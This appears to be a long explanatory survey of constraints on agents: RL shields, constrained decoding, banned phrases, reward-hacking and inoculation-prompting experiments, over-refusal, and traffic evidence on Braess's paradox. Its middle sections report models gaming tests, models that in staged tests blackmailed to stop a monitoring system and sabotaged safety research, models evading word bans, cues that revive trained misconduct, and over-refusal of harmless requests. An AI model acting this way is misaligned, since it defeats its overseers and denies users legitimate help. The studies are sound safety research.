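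*Follow the STARs* also tested the shields on 383 random grids, where a robot earned rewards in one region and had to keep visiting another. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often than a robot whose policy had only been made more random. Stronger enforcement brought more visits but lower rewards, especially when the two regions were far apart.

### Penalties instead of bans

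A designer who can't list every harmful state can instead penalize the agent for changing the environment. However, the agent may then undo its useful work to avoid the penalty, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

Suppose a kitchen robot earns 10 points for taking a cake out of the oven before it burns. It then loses 1 point for every minute the kitchen differs from how it would have been without the robot's actions. If the robot had done nothing, the cake would have burned. Leaving the good cake on the table for ten minutes loses the robot all 10 points, so it scores higher if it collects the reward and then puts the cake back to burn.

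The designer could instead compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot would then have no reason to put the cake back, but it would also have no reason to close the oven door it had opened.

Extra rewards can also have unwanted effects. Carr and colleagues gave agents extra reward for getting closer to their goals (or, in one task, to valuable rocks). The agents learned faster at first, but their final performance was sometimes worse. Those without a shield also seemed to take more risks while exploring. Adding a shield improved performance with either kind of reward.

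## Experiments with banned tokens and corrected training in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Engineers can also apply an action mask to these tokens, a technique called constrained decoding. They use it, for example, to make a model's answers follow the rules of JSON, a common data format.

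### Masking one token at a time

Suppose a model generates texts of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second token is either x or y, and the probability of x is 0.99 after A and 0.1 after B. Now suppose a rule bans x.

| Text | No ban | Masking | Model's own distribution over permitted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| Ay | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.091 |
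| Bx | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| By | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.909 |

The mask changes nothing at the first token, because A and B are both permitted. The model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and then has to write y, which it would rarely have written there. If the model instead wrote complete texts and a program threw away those containing x, about 91% of the remaining texts would start with B. This method keeps By ten times as likely as Ay, as it was before the ban. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets the goal of preserving the ratios between permitted texts in constrained decoding. A soft optimizer that accounts for a ban from the start also preserves these ratios.

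The gap can be large even under a simple rule. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits, and a rule allows only zeros after an initial 0, which leaves 17 permitted strings. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0.

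In their 2024 work on grammar-aligned decoding, Park and colleagues proposed a correction. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will turn out valid if the model continues freely after that token, as Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues explain in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). That chance is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The products are 0.009 and 0.09, so the corrected model starts with B 91% of the time. Computing this chance exactly would require checking every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimated it from earlier samples, but the estimates could take thousands of samples to become accurate.

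Throwing away invalid texts is often impractical too. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a test file for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 attempts followed the rules. Their method starts with a text written under a mask, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest under the same mask. It then randomly keeps one of the two versions, with odds that depend on how probable each text is under the model and how likely masked writing was to produce it. Repeating this brings the results closer to the model's own distribution. Bug-finding programs that started from these texts reached more of the tested code than they did when starting from texts made with ordinary masking.

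*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows how the distortion builds up over a long text. If the permitted tokens have a combined probability of α at some step, the mask shifts the model's distribution at that step by −ln α nats, and these shifts add up. In the two-token example, masking shifts the model by 4.16 nats on average. Restricting the model's original distribution to permitted texts would shift it by only 2.31 nats, the minimum possible under the ban. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that faster systems, in which one model drafts tokens and another checks them, have the same distortion if they consult only the mask at each step.

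When invalid tokens are masked, a model sometimes never finishes its output. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) mentions models that keep adding blank spaces to JSON. The mask doesn't block these spaces because JSON allows them between items.

Training a model for the rules it will face can change its earlier choices. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models this way on three tasks and at three model sizes. When these models then picked the most likely permitted token at each step, they did 9.8 points better on average than untrained models under the same mask. Like the agents that trained behind a safety filter, these models could adapt to a restriction that stayed in place.

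### Effects on the quality of answers

Although masking distorts a model's choices, it can't make a permitted correct answer less likely if everything before that answer stays the same. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this with a short formula. Let P be the probability of the correct answer without a mask, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the combined probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step of that answer. With the mask, the probability becomes

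P / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …)

No Z value exceeds 1, so the result is at least P, but the gain may be small. If By is the correct answer in the two-token example, masking raises its probability only from 0.09 to 0.1, while the model's own distribution over permitted texts would give it 0.909.

Several earlier studies, including one by Tam and colleagues in 2024, had found that constrained decoding made models worse at reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most of the measured loss arose because the studies compared different prompts and answer formats. In one test, models joined the last letters of four names. Each model first reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer, with or without constrained decoding. For six Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, constrained decoding raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 60.7% to 66.1%.

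Changing the format had larger effects, in both directions. Under a mask, Qwen3-4B scored 41.9% when it had to reason inside a JSON answer and 60.4% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3-8B scored higher inside JSON, at 78.4% versus 72.4%. The theorem doesn't cover these comparisons, because the reasoning changed. A mask on the reasoning can also block steps that lead to the correct answer.

### Banned phrases

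Banning phrases can damage a model's writing, depending largely on what else the ban removes. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from overusing certain words and phrases. Google's Gemma-3-12b, for example, used the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

The simplest ban forbids the first token of each phrase. If a model splits "catatonic" into the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning the word this way also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, Gemma's writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, as judged by another language model. Its stories became repetitive, ungrammatical and incoherent.

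Paech and colleagues instead let the model write until a complete banned phrase appears. Their program returns to the first token of the phrase, makes that token less likely and has the model continue from there. This removed all the banned patterns, and the writing was slightly better than without a ban. However, it produced text 69% to 96% more slowly because the model had to rewrite so often.

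They therefore also trained Gemma to avoid the phrases. Their method changes the model's preferences at the point where a banned phrase would begin, and penalizes changes to the scores of unrelated tokens. It removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, had the same target and examples but removed only 80% to 82% of the phrases and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points.

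Models can also replace a banned phrase with a similar one. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around banned words with small spelling changes or related word forms, as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict.

### Two ways a correction can spread

Training, unlike a mask, changes the network's weights, the numbers it uses to process every text. Correcting the answer to one prompt can therefore change the answers to others, in two ways.

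Training can produce new behavior through optimization or generalization. In optimization, a model penalized for one behavior may turn to another that still scores well. In generalization, the model may respond to new prompts as it did to those in training, even if training never rewarded that behavior on the new prompts. To tell the two apart, researchers can check whether the new behavior would have raised the score in training. For example, a model that learns a second way to cheat on coding tests has found another source of reward. If it starts threatening people in emails, the coding tests can't have rewarded that directly.

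### Permitting reward hacking to stop its spread

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. A model that should write a working program might make the program quit before any test can fail. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When narrow training leads to broad misconduct like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

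When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but most of the wider misconduct didn't follow. This technique is called inoculation prompting. It changes neither the available actions nor the reward, so the difference must come from how the network generalizes. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn to link reward hacking with general misconduct from the text they are first trained on. A prompt that permits hacking gives the model another explanation for the hacking.

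Forbidding hacking in the prompt isn't a strict ban either, because the model can still hack and training still rewards it for doing so. Closing the loophole in the task removes the option.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that hacking was the way to pass. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Two came from staged situations in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The other eight came from conversations with an automated auditor.

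The five runs that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about as low as models that never learned to hack. Models trained on tasks without the loopholes also showed no such rise in misconduct. The strict ban and the permission therefore both limited the spread of misconduct, but only the ban stopped the hacking.

Teaching the model in advance that hacking was acceptable worked less well. Before the coding tasks, Jose and Stastny trained the same model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even in debates. Yet after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A different set of documents linked hacking with a particular style of ethical reasoning, and that style spread once the model learned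 to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at least at the scale they tested, such documents can create a new link more easily than they can break an old one.

A second replication, at the UK AI Security Institute, found a weaker effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. Their prompts described the hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most training settings, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In the four most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misaligned behavior over six tests was 4.0% to 6.4%, and GPT-OSS-120b barely changed.

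They also tried six prompts with Olmo-7B, one training run each, and found no clear benefit from inoculation. On the two tests with the most misconduct, the highest rates occurred with inoculation prompts. But misconduct was rare overall, and participants in an online discussion of the work by Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret.

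### Which permissions work

The effect of an inoculation prompt depends heavily on its wording. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy example answers instead of rewarding the models' own attempts. In one experiment, Qwen-2-7B learned from programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts included a request for such programs, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct programs under ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it did better than before training, perhaps because the examples still taught it to write valid code. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts doesn't explain the effect by itself.

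In another experiment, Gemma 2B was trained on conversations in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In general, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training were better at preventing it afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where it could be measured.

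Inoculation can also leave the behavior in place for certain prompts. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues studied models trained on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some extent.

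Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same problem with other corrections. They trained models on insecure code, but mixed in harmless material, followed the code with harmless material, or gave the code a harmless explanation. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as code, except in the last row, where it was a note that the answer was for a class.

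| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mix | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The later chats removed most of the problem even when the cue was present, while mixing mainly hid it. All four models would have passed a test on ordinary questions. In the corridor example, the tester who watched only the banned door missed a change at the fork. A tester who used only prompts unlike the original training would make the opposite mistake here, missing the problem that remains on prompts similar to it.

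A prompt can cue a trained behavior even when it means the opposite of the prompt used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without that prompt, the model almost never identified itself as Hitler when asked its name in the same format, compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. With the prompt, it nearly always did. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced many such answers, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

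These experiments trained models on example answers, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to that method by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it wrote itself. Misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt was about 12%, compared with 22% when another model wrote the answers. Prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

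### Penalizing the hack instead

Developers who can detect reward hacking may not need to permit it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared four ways to reduce the hacking that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learns from examples. Penalties of different sizes and inoculation prompts all reduced hacking to below 20%, and removing the hacks from the examples beforehand kept it near zero throughout training. Inoculation worked faster than penalties, but it also reduced real task performance early in training. Performance only partly recovered with inoculation, while with penalties it recovered and kept improving.

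*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties and inoculation prompts in Qwen3-4B on one task where the model could overwrite its tests and another where it could earn extra reward by flattering a patient. Models trained with the best of these measures performed about as well as models trained without the loophole, so a penalty does not necessarily push a model toward a worse substitute. But a penalty requires a reliable way to detect the hack, while an inoculation prompt only requires developers to know what kind of behavior to expect.

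### When refusal training spreads too far

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. For example, it might decline to explain how to "kill" a computer process. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure this using safe questions that sound risky.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on data that included harmful requests paired with refusals. The trained models resisted more than 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of requests that only seemed toxic. Early in training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, became more likely to refuse even an ordinary request.

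The examples didn't reward refusing harmless requests, so these refusals are a case of generalization. A training step on one request also changes the answers to requests that the network represents similarly. If "kill a process" is represented close to a violent request, part of the refusal carries over. This distance has little to do with the number of steps between two states in a Markov decision process, and requests that look unrelated to a person may be close together in the network's representation.

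*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked for the features that cause the overlap. It removed only the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests, so "Write a detailed guide to making a bomb" might become "Write a detailed guide to making". In the models' internal states, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these leftover phrases than harmless requests they answered. This correlation fits the explanation, but *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of why correctly labeled training has this effect. Proposed remedies include teaching the model to separate harmful from harmless requests more sharply before safety training, and adjusting its internal states while it answers.

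### Targeted fixes for ten failures

Targeted corrections can work well when developers check for side effects while choosing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for corrections to ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, the agents proposed ways to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of that failure and rejected methods that significantly reduced mathematical skill, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

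For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the ideas that 28 human researchers proposed for seven of the failures, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Many of the methods included protections against side effects. About 63% penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior or mixed in ordinary training examples. About 55% used pairs of examples that were nearly identical except for the feature that should change the answer. One method for reducing deception paired true and false claims in the same wording, so the model couldn't learn to reject every claim phrased that way.

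Fixes developed against a single test generalized poorly. One group of agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the documents it was processing. On the test they optimized for, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one and widened the gap by 11.9% in the other.

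Single tests also rewarded excessive refusal. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check for excessive refusal. On a similar test, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. This is partly due to optimization, since a model that refuses everything does very well on a test of harmful requests, and a search guided by that test will favor methods that increase refusal. Ordinary refusal training also produces excessive refusal, without any such search.

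Chen and colleagues then had agents try to fix ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in the larger models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Fixing one kind seldom made another significantly worse. Of 340 trained versions of GLM, 116 improved on all ten, and only two declined significantly on any. Smaller declines were common, however. For example, 135 versions became somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests.

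The main conflict was again with helpfulness. The checks rejected 73 versions of GLM, 69 of them at least partly for refusing too much. The highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.02 on the combined safety score, against 21.61 for the best permitted one. The checks acted as a ban on part of the agents' search, which reduced the best available score by more than half but excluded models that had become safer by refusing harmless requests.

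In a final experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agents could only write training data, and the checks rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of the ten failures or refused more harmless requests. The best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% for alignment in an automated audit, close to the released model's 72%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their checks could miss harm to abilities they didn't measure.

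## Field and laboratory evidence on road closures

Theorems about Braess's paradox show that closing a road can shorten every trip, but not how often this happens on real streets. Researchers have simulated closures on city maps, paid volunteers to choose routes in a laboratory, and counted traffic around roads that actually closed. The simulations and experiments, like the theorems, keep the number of drivers fixed, although people in a real city can also take the bus or stay at home.

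### Simulated closures on real maps

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, mapped the main roads of three cities. For each city, they calculated the equilibrium for drivers who all make the same trip. They then closed one direction of one stretch of road at a time and recalculated the equilibrium.

| City | Trip | Vehicles per hour | Links tested | Closures that reduced delay |
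|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 10,000 | 246 | 6 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 10,000 | 217 | 7 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 18,000 | 319 | 12 |

About 3% of the closures helped. In Boston, the helpful ones included parts of Charles and Main streets, according to Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel*.

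Youn and colleagues don't report how much time each closure saved, but their other results imply an upper limit. In Boston, the average trip at equilibrium took 1.30 times as long as it would if a controller assigned the routes. No closure can shorten the average trip more than that controller could, so none could save more than 23% of travel time (1 − 1/1.30). The same calculation gives limits of 19% for London and 22% for New York. The actual savings may be much smaller.

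The simulation assumes that a road's travel time rises very steeply once it is full:

time = empty-road time · (1 + 0.2 · (traffic / capacity)¹⁰)

In Youn and colleagues' model of Boston, congestion adds 2% to travel time at 80% of a road's capacity, 20% at full capacity and 124% at 120% of capacity. The model gives every road the same speed limit and includes only traffic between one origin and one destination. They tested closures at the traffic level where uncoordinated driving wastes the most time. Other trips may need the roads that slow this traffic, so the 3% is not an estimate of how many streets a city should close.

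*Detecting Braess Routes* (Burov, Kizilkale and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic between 12 pairs of places in Montgomery County, Maryland. The study removed whole routes from the options a navigation system offers, rather than closing roads, so a residential street can stay open to its residents while through traffic goes elsewhere. The program removes the route whose loss reduces total delay the most, recalculates the equilibrium, and repeats until no further removal reduces the delay.

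In light traffic, with 500 vehicles, no removal helped, which agrees with the theory. The program reduced delay by 3.2% with 1,600 vehicles, 11.8% with 2,600 and 8.1% with 3,300. However, the researchers had added some links to the real map to test more routes, and part of the gain may depend on these links. Drivers might also switch to a navigation system that still offers the removed routes.

Simulations like these can be inaccurate when people change their plans. *Does Traffic Really Disappear When Roads are Closed?* (Melia and Calvert, 2021) cites two studies that compared traffic models with what happened after real reductions in road capacity. The models did poorly in both. In one case, a sporting event, the predicted congestion did not occur because people had adjusted their travel in advance.

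### Route choices in the laboratory

An experiment can add or remove a link while keeping everything else the same. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) used Braess's network but changed the costs. At equilibrium, 18 travelers should pay 300 points each without the link and 360 with it.

Participants chose a route 40 times with the link and 40 times without it. Some started with the link and others without, but the order made no difference. When the link was open, their choices slowly converged on the route that used it, even though their earnings fell sharply.

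In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2010) tested a larger network on 180 students in ten groups of 18. The network had four routes, or six when two free links were open. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. In each round, a student received 290 points minus the cost of the trip. Students earned $1 for every 60 points in 12 randomly drawn rounds, an average of $15.57, plus $5 for showing up. After each round, half the groups saw everyone's choices, while students in the other half saw only their own payoff and how many people had taken their route.

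| | Predicted | Groups that saw all choices | Groups that saw only their own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff with the links | 50 | 56.6 | 62.9 |
| Average payoff without the links | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Drop in travel cost after the links closed | 21% | 15% | 13% |

Closing the links helped only about two-thirds as much as predicted. While the links were open, some students stayed on the old routes, which made the new ones less crowded. After the links closed, the students didn't always split evenly enough to reach the lowest cost.

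The links did more harm as the students gained experience, so a short trial would have understated the harm. In the groups that saw all choices, an average of 9.4 of the 18 students used the links in the first round and 15.6 in the last. In both kinds of group, the average payoff had fallen to about 55 by the final ten rounds.

All ten groups played with the links first, so practice could explain part of the later improvement. It probably explains little, because order had no effect in the simpler network and the students were close to equilibrium within a few rounds of losing the links.

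Students behaved very differently from each other. In one typical group, one student kept to a single route in each network, while four others switched almost every round. The group as a whole still came close to equilibrium. *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which people kept switching routes in a network without the extra link, but mostly stopped once the link was there.

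Other laboratory experiments have also found the paradox. In *Network architecture and traffic flows* (2009), Morgan, Orzen and Sefton found that payoffs fell after a link opened, as predicted, although traffic differed from the equilibrium in some systematic ways. Gisches and Rapoport describe this and several other results as weaker support for the paradox than the original experiment. They also mention a 2006 experiment with groups of 10, 20 and 40 people that strongly supported it.

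These experiments are good evidence that people fall into the trap when they can't avoid the trip and care only about its cost. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) points out that experimenters make saving travel time the only aim in the laboratory. Real drivers may prefer a familiar or scenic road, and nobody knows exactly what each of them wants.

### Three famous closures

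The best-known real example, and one of the oldest, comes from Stuttgart. In 1970 J. D. Murchland passed on an observation by Walter Knödel. As Goncalves Moreira and Zverovich retell it, large investments in the city center's roads didn't bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. This fits the paradox, but it is a secondhand remark, not a traffic study. The city had also just changed other roads, so drivers may still have been getting used to them.

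New York transportation commissioner Lucius Riccio closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, as Tittel recounts in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*. Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* reports that traffic flowed better than usual, although people had predicted chaos. Plus Magazine presents the closure as a case of Braess's paradox.

However, Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, when fewer people drive to work. The predictions of chaos may have kept other drivers at home, and drivers had little time to find a new equilibrium in one day. Youn and colleagues call the evidence behind such anecdotes "sketchy", and one of their examples is a newspaper report about 42nd Street. Traffic may well have flowed better that day, but this doesn't show that 42nd Street normally slows traffic down.

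Seoul demolished an expressway that ran above the Cheonggyecheon stream and built a park along the water. Melia and Calvert cite a 2012 study by Chung, Hwang and Bae that found a significant shift from driving to public transport, especially near the demolished road. With fewer cars on the road, the remaining drivers could have gone faster without Braess's paradox. The case would be good evidence for the paradox if travel times had improved while the amount of traffic stayed about the same, as in the popular version that Rickard repeats in *Braess's Paradox*.

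Nagurney (2010), who studies the paradox, asked a colleague who knew the Seoul project about it, and he said that he and others considered it a great success. Because the project restored a river and its parks, it could have succeeded for many reasons, so their opinion is weak evidence about travel times. The Seoul case is evidence that a city can cope with losing a major road, but not that the road had been slowing everyone down.

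The number of trips can help distinguish the paradox from other explanations. In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson (2026) modeled Braess's original network with drivers who travel less when trips cost more. Opening the link raised the cost of a trip from 70.14 to 80.00 and reduced travel from 3.66 to 3.33 units, so closing it would increase travel by about 10%. Levinson also tried 143 versions of drivers' demand. Travel fell in all 97 versions where the link raised costs and rose in the other 46.

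If a closure removes a harmful link and nothing else changes, drivers should make more trips afterwards. A drop in traffic after a closure usually suggests that the closure made driving slower or less convenient, and is not evidence of Braess's paradox.

### Traffic that disappears

Such disappearances are common. Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin (2002), in *Disappearing traffic?*, examined more than 70 cases from eleven countries in which cars lost road space, including bridge repairs, new bus lanes, pedestrian zones and earthquakes. They obtained 63 measurements of the change in traffic, some of them from the same place at different times. Each measurement is

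change = [(B + D) − (A + C)] / A

where A and B are the traffic on the altered road before and after, and C and D are the traffic on the surrounding roads before and after.

When Munich closed a bridge in 1988, the bridge lost 32,000 vehicles and other routes gained the same number. When London closed Tower Bridge for a month in 1993, the bridge lost 44,242 vehicles but other routes gained only 8,737, so total traffic fell by 35,505 vehicles, or 80% of the bridge's former traffic.

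Traffic fell in 51 of the 63 measurements and rose in 11. The mean change was −21.9% and the median −10.6%. The median is the better guide, because a few extreme cases skew the mean. In Nuremberg, for example, traffic in the area fell over five years by 147% of what the closed road had carried, which was possible only because the city had also taken other measures to reduce driving. Many of the smaller changes could be normal variation.

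Retellings often overstate how much traffic disappears. An earlier review, *Evidence on the Effects of Road Capacity Reduction on Traffic Levels*, found that altered roads lost an average of 41% of their traffic and that less than half of this reappeared on other roads. The average net loss was 25% of the altered road's former traffic. Rapid Transition Alliance's *Reducing roads can cause traffic to evaporate* calls this a "25% average overall reduction in traffic". But if the altered road had carried a tenth of the area's traffic, the area's total would fall by only 2.5%.

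The effect can also change over time. Three months after Orpington, a suburb of London, closed its high street, 53% of the street's former traffic had disappeared from the area. After a year, traffic was slightly above its old level. In Cambridge, traffic hardly changed in the year after each of two road closures, but it fell by 8% over four years as the city took further measures.

Some effects outlast the closure. After the Tasman Bridge in Hobart, Australia, collapsed in 1975, 61% of its traffic disappeared. Five months after the bridge was restored, traffic was still down 14%. People who have changed their habits, jobs or homes may not change them back when a road reopens.

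Cairns and colleagues attribute the variation to how much spare capacity the other roads have. If there is enough, most drivers simply take another route, as in Munich. Otherwise, people also travel at other times, combine errands, share cars, use public transport or go somewhere else. Many would have changed their plans anyway. On one major commuter route, as many as half the cars were different from one day to the next, although the total stayed about the same.

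### Telling the responses apart

Traffic near a closed road can fall because people drive less or because they switch to roads without traffic counters. The table shows how the data would differ between these two cases if all drivers responded the same way.

| Response | Counts on nearby roads | Counts across the region | Travel surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers reroute nearby | Rise by as much as the closed road lost | Show no change farther away | Same trips by car, on new routes |
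| Drivers reroute far away | Rise little or not at all | Rise on distant roads | Same trips by car, on new routes |
| People change or drop their trips | Rise little or not at all | Show no matching rise | Fewer car trips, or trips to other places |

Traffic counts near a closure can't by themselves distinguish between the last two responses. Most of the cases that Cairns and colleagues collected relied on counters that local authorities had already installed. Melia and Calvert therefore regard the results as evidence that traffic disappears from the area around a closure, but not necessarily from the whole city.

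Traffic counts also have to cover enough of the day. In the Swiss town of Aarau, a change to the center's roads seemed to reduce traffic by 20% in the evening peak, but traffic over 24 hours had increased by 14%. Someone who measured only the rush hour could have concluded that drivers were staying at home when they were traveling at other times.

Melia and Calvert surveyed residents of Taunton, an English town that closed one central street to cars in 2019. Of the 147 who answered a question about how they had adapted, 144 still drove to the same places but took another route home, which added 0.4 to 0.8 miles to the trip. Only 12 reported any other change, such as walking to some places instead. Car use didn't change significantly.

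Melia and Calvert found a different response in Bristol, where climate protesters closed a central bridge for five weekdays in July 2019. They used data from number-plate cameras across the city to compare traffic and travel times on four days of the closure with those on the same weekdays in the weeks before and after. They left out the Wednesday, when protesters also blocked another road.

| Area | Change in traffic | Change in average travel time |
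|---|---|---|
| City center | −6.8% | +11.1% |
| Rest of the city | −2.3% | +2.9% |
| Combined | −2.5% | +3.4% |

The closure reduced traffic even in the outer areas, well beyond the bridge, though less than in the center, so it's unlikely that all the missing cars had moved there. But the cameras didn't cover every road or the whole urban area, and could count one car several times. The protest was well publicized, so people may have postponed trips they would have made during a permanent closure. Trips became fewer and slower, the opposite of what Levinson's model predicts when a city closes a harmful link.

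Counting people as well as cars can reveal a change in how people travel. After Oxford restricted cars in its center, about 700 to 800 fewer people a day arrived by car and parked, but about 2,000 more arrived by bus. Counting only cars would have suggested that the center was losing visitors.

Paris closed roads along the Seine to cars in 2013 and 2016. A regional commission concluded in 2017 that the second closure had worsened traffic across the city and that no traffic had disappeared. Melia and Calvert disagree with parts of this conclusion. Traffic in the city had fallen by 3%, but it had already been falling at about that rate, so the closure may not have been the cause. Comparing the affected roads with similar roads in places without a closure would help to separate the closure's effect from the general trend.

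Traffic counts on the motorway around Paris also fell, while congestion there got worse. A counter records only the cars that pass it, so a traffic jam can lower the count even if nobody has given up a trip. Researchers therefore need travel times as well as counts. The city later reported that traffic on parallel roads fell by 5% to 18% during 2017, but its figures don't show whether drivers changed their trips or moved to more distant roads.

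According to Melia and Calvert, as of 2021 nobody had done a comprehensive study of both traffic and travel behavior before and after a major street became a pedestrian zone. Their Taunton project was meant to do this, but the council made only one of three planned street closures and could not provide the traffic counts.

### Which closures people hear about

Most closures don't make traffic faster. Cairns and colleagues found that serious, lasting disruption was rare, but this is much weaker than finding that traffic improved. Congestion that was bad before a change often stayed bad.

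In one of their cases, the British government turned a lane of the M4 motorway near London into a bus lane in 1999. Rush-hour trips did get faster, both for buses and taxis and for the cars that had lost a lane. Before the change, drivers sped up on the three-lane stretch and then got stuck where the road narrowed to two. Afterwards, cars stayed in two lanes throughout. The improvement came from a smoother approach to the bottleneck, not from drivers choosing better routes, so faster traffic after a closure doesn't establish Braess's paradox either.

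Successful closures are also more likely to show up in the evidence. Cairns and colleagues acknowledge that cities have tended to approve only the better-planned schemes. A closure that unexpectedly improves traffic makes a better story than one that adds two minutes to a trip. Accidents such as the Tasman Bridge collapse avoid part of this problem, because nobody selected the bridge for closure based on how good the alternatives were, but such accidents can disrupt much more than traffic.

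Schemes that go badly may end before anyone can measure their long-term effects. The English town of Dunstable opened a bus lane in September 1999, just as children returned to school and while another road into the same junction was under repair. The traffic lights were set wrongly at first. The town removed the lane after ten weeks of complaints. Monitoring suggested that the lane could have improved traffic with different signal settings.

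## Records of AI agents in use under blocklists and fixes

AI agents are language models that browse websites, run programs and edit files. A company that runs them can read a transcript of every step they take. When a website, filter or person blocks a step, the agent can stop, ask for permission, try something similar or look for another way to finish the task. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published records of what their models did.

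### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

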